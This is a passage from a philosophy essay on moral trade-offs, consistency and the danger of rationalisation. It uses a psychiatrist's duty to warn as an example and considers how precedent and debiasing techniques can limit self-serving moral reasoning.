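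Guzmán and colleagues presented these results as evidence against Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people and can't be traded against anything else. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that no version of it explains why the compromises are so consistent. They think an unconscious system works out which option is most right, since nobody could keep track of so many comparisons deliberately. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* gives some support to the idea that such choices don't depend on deliberation. When people had to make moral trade-offs quickly, their choices were linked to the values they had endorsed in a questionnaire just as strongly when they were distracted or drunk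 as when they weren't.

However, Guzmán and colleagues go too far when they say that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. Rounding aside, someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would be consistent, because she would always choose the option with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. That rule can't explain the average results, since participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But some individuals may have used a similar rule without weighing anything.

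The study also asked people to compare lives with lives, and told them exactly how many were at stake. They may be less consistent when they compare a promise with an injury. A person can also be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who gave foreigners' lives half the weight she gave her compatriots' in every scenario would pass the test.

### The danger of rationalisation

People can misuse these methods to justify what they already wanted to do. If the psychiatrist is mainly afraid of being sued, she can add a suitable clause to one of her duties, widen a range or choose the precedent she likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence that people often reason badly about morality. Jonathan Haidt found that they may be unable to say anything in defence of their moral intuitions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers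 read a set of dilemmas affected both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is worrying for reflective equilibrium because it suggests that philosophers may have been adjusting their principles to fit verdicts that partly depended on the order of the dilemmas.

A complete theory would not prevent self-serving reasoning. A utilitarian psychiatrist who would rather not get involved can persuade herself that a patient's threat is empty, or that a warning would frighten away future patients and cost more lives. Justice Clark may have been right about the consequences of warnings, but a person who wanted to keep quiet would find his argument convenient even if he was wrong. People can also choose a theory because they like its verdicts.

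A better reply is that the psychiatrist can make rationalisation harder. She can set her ranges before she knows which patient they will apply to, or ask a colleague who doesn't know the patient to set them. She can ask whether she would reach the same verdict if the threatened woman were her own sister, or if the patient were someone she disliked. If she considers several similar cases, she can go through them again in a different order and distrust any verdict that changes.

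Precedent also helps, as long as people have to state their reasons. If a committee keeps quiet because the patient is a well-known surgeon, it has to record that reason, and most committees would be ashamed to. If it instead gives a respectable reason, such as his agreeing to enter hospital, it must accept the same reason from patients it cares less about. But if the first decision was biased, a committee that follows precedent will repeat the bias. Ross suggested that some of our strongest moral repulsions might be relics of old taboos. A committee therefore needs to be able to overrule its past decisions, though its members may then be tempted to overrule the ones they find inconvenient.
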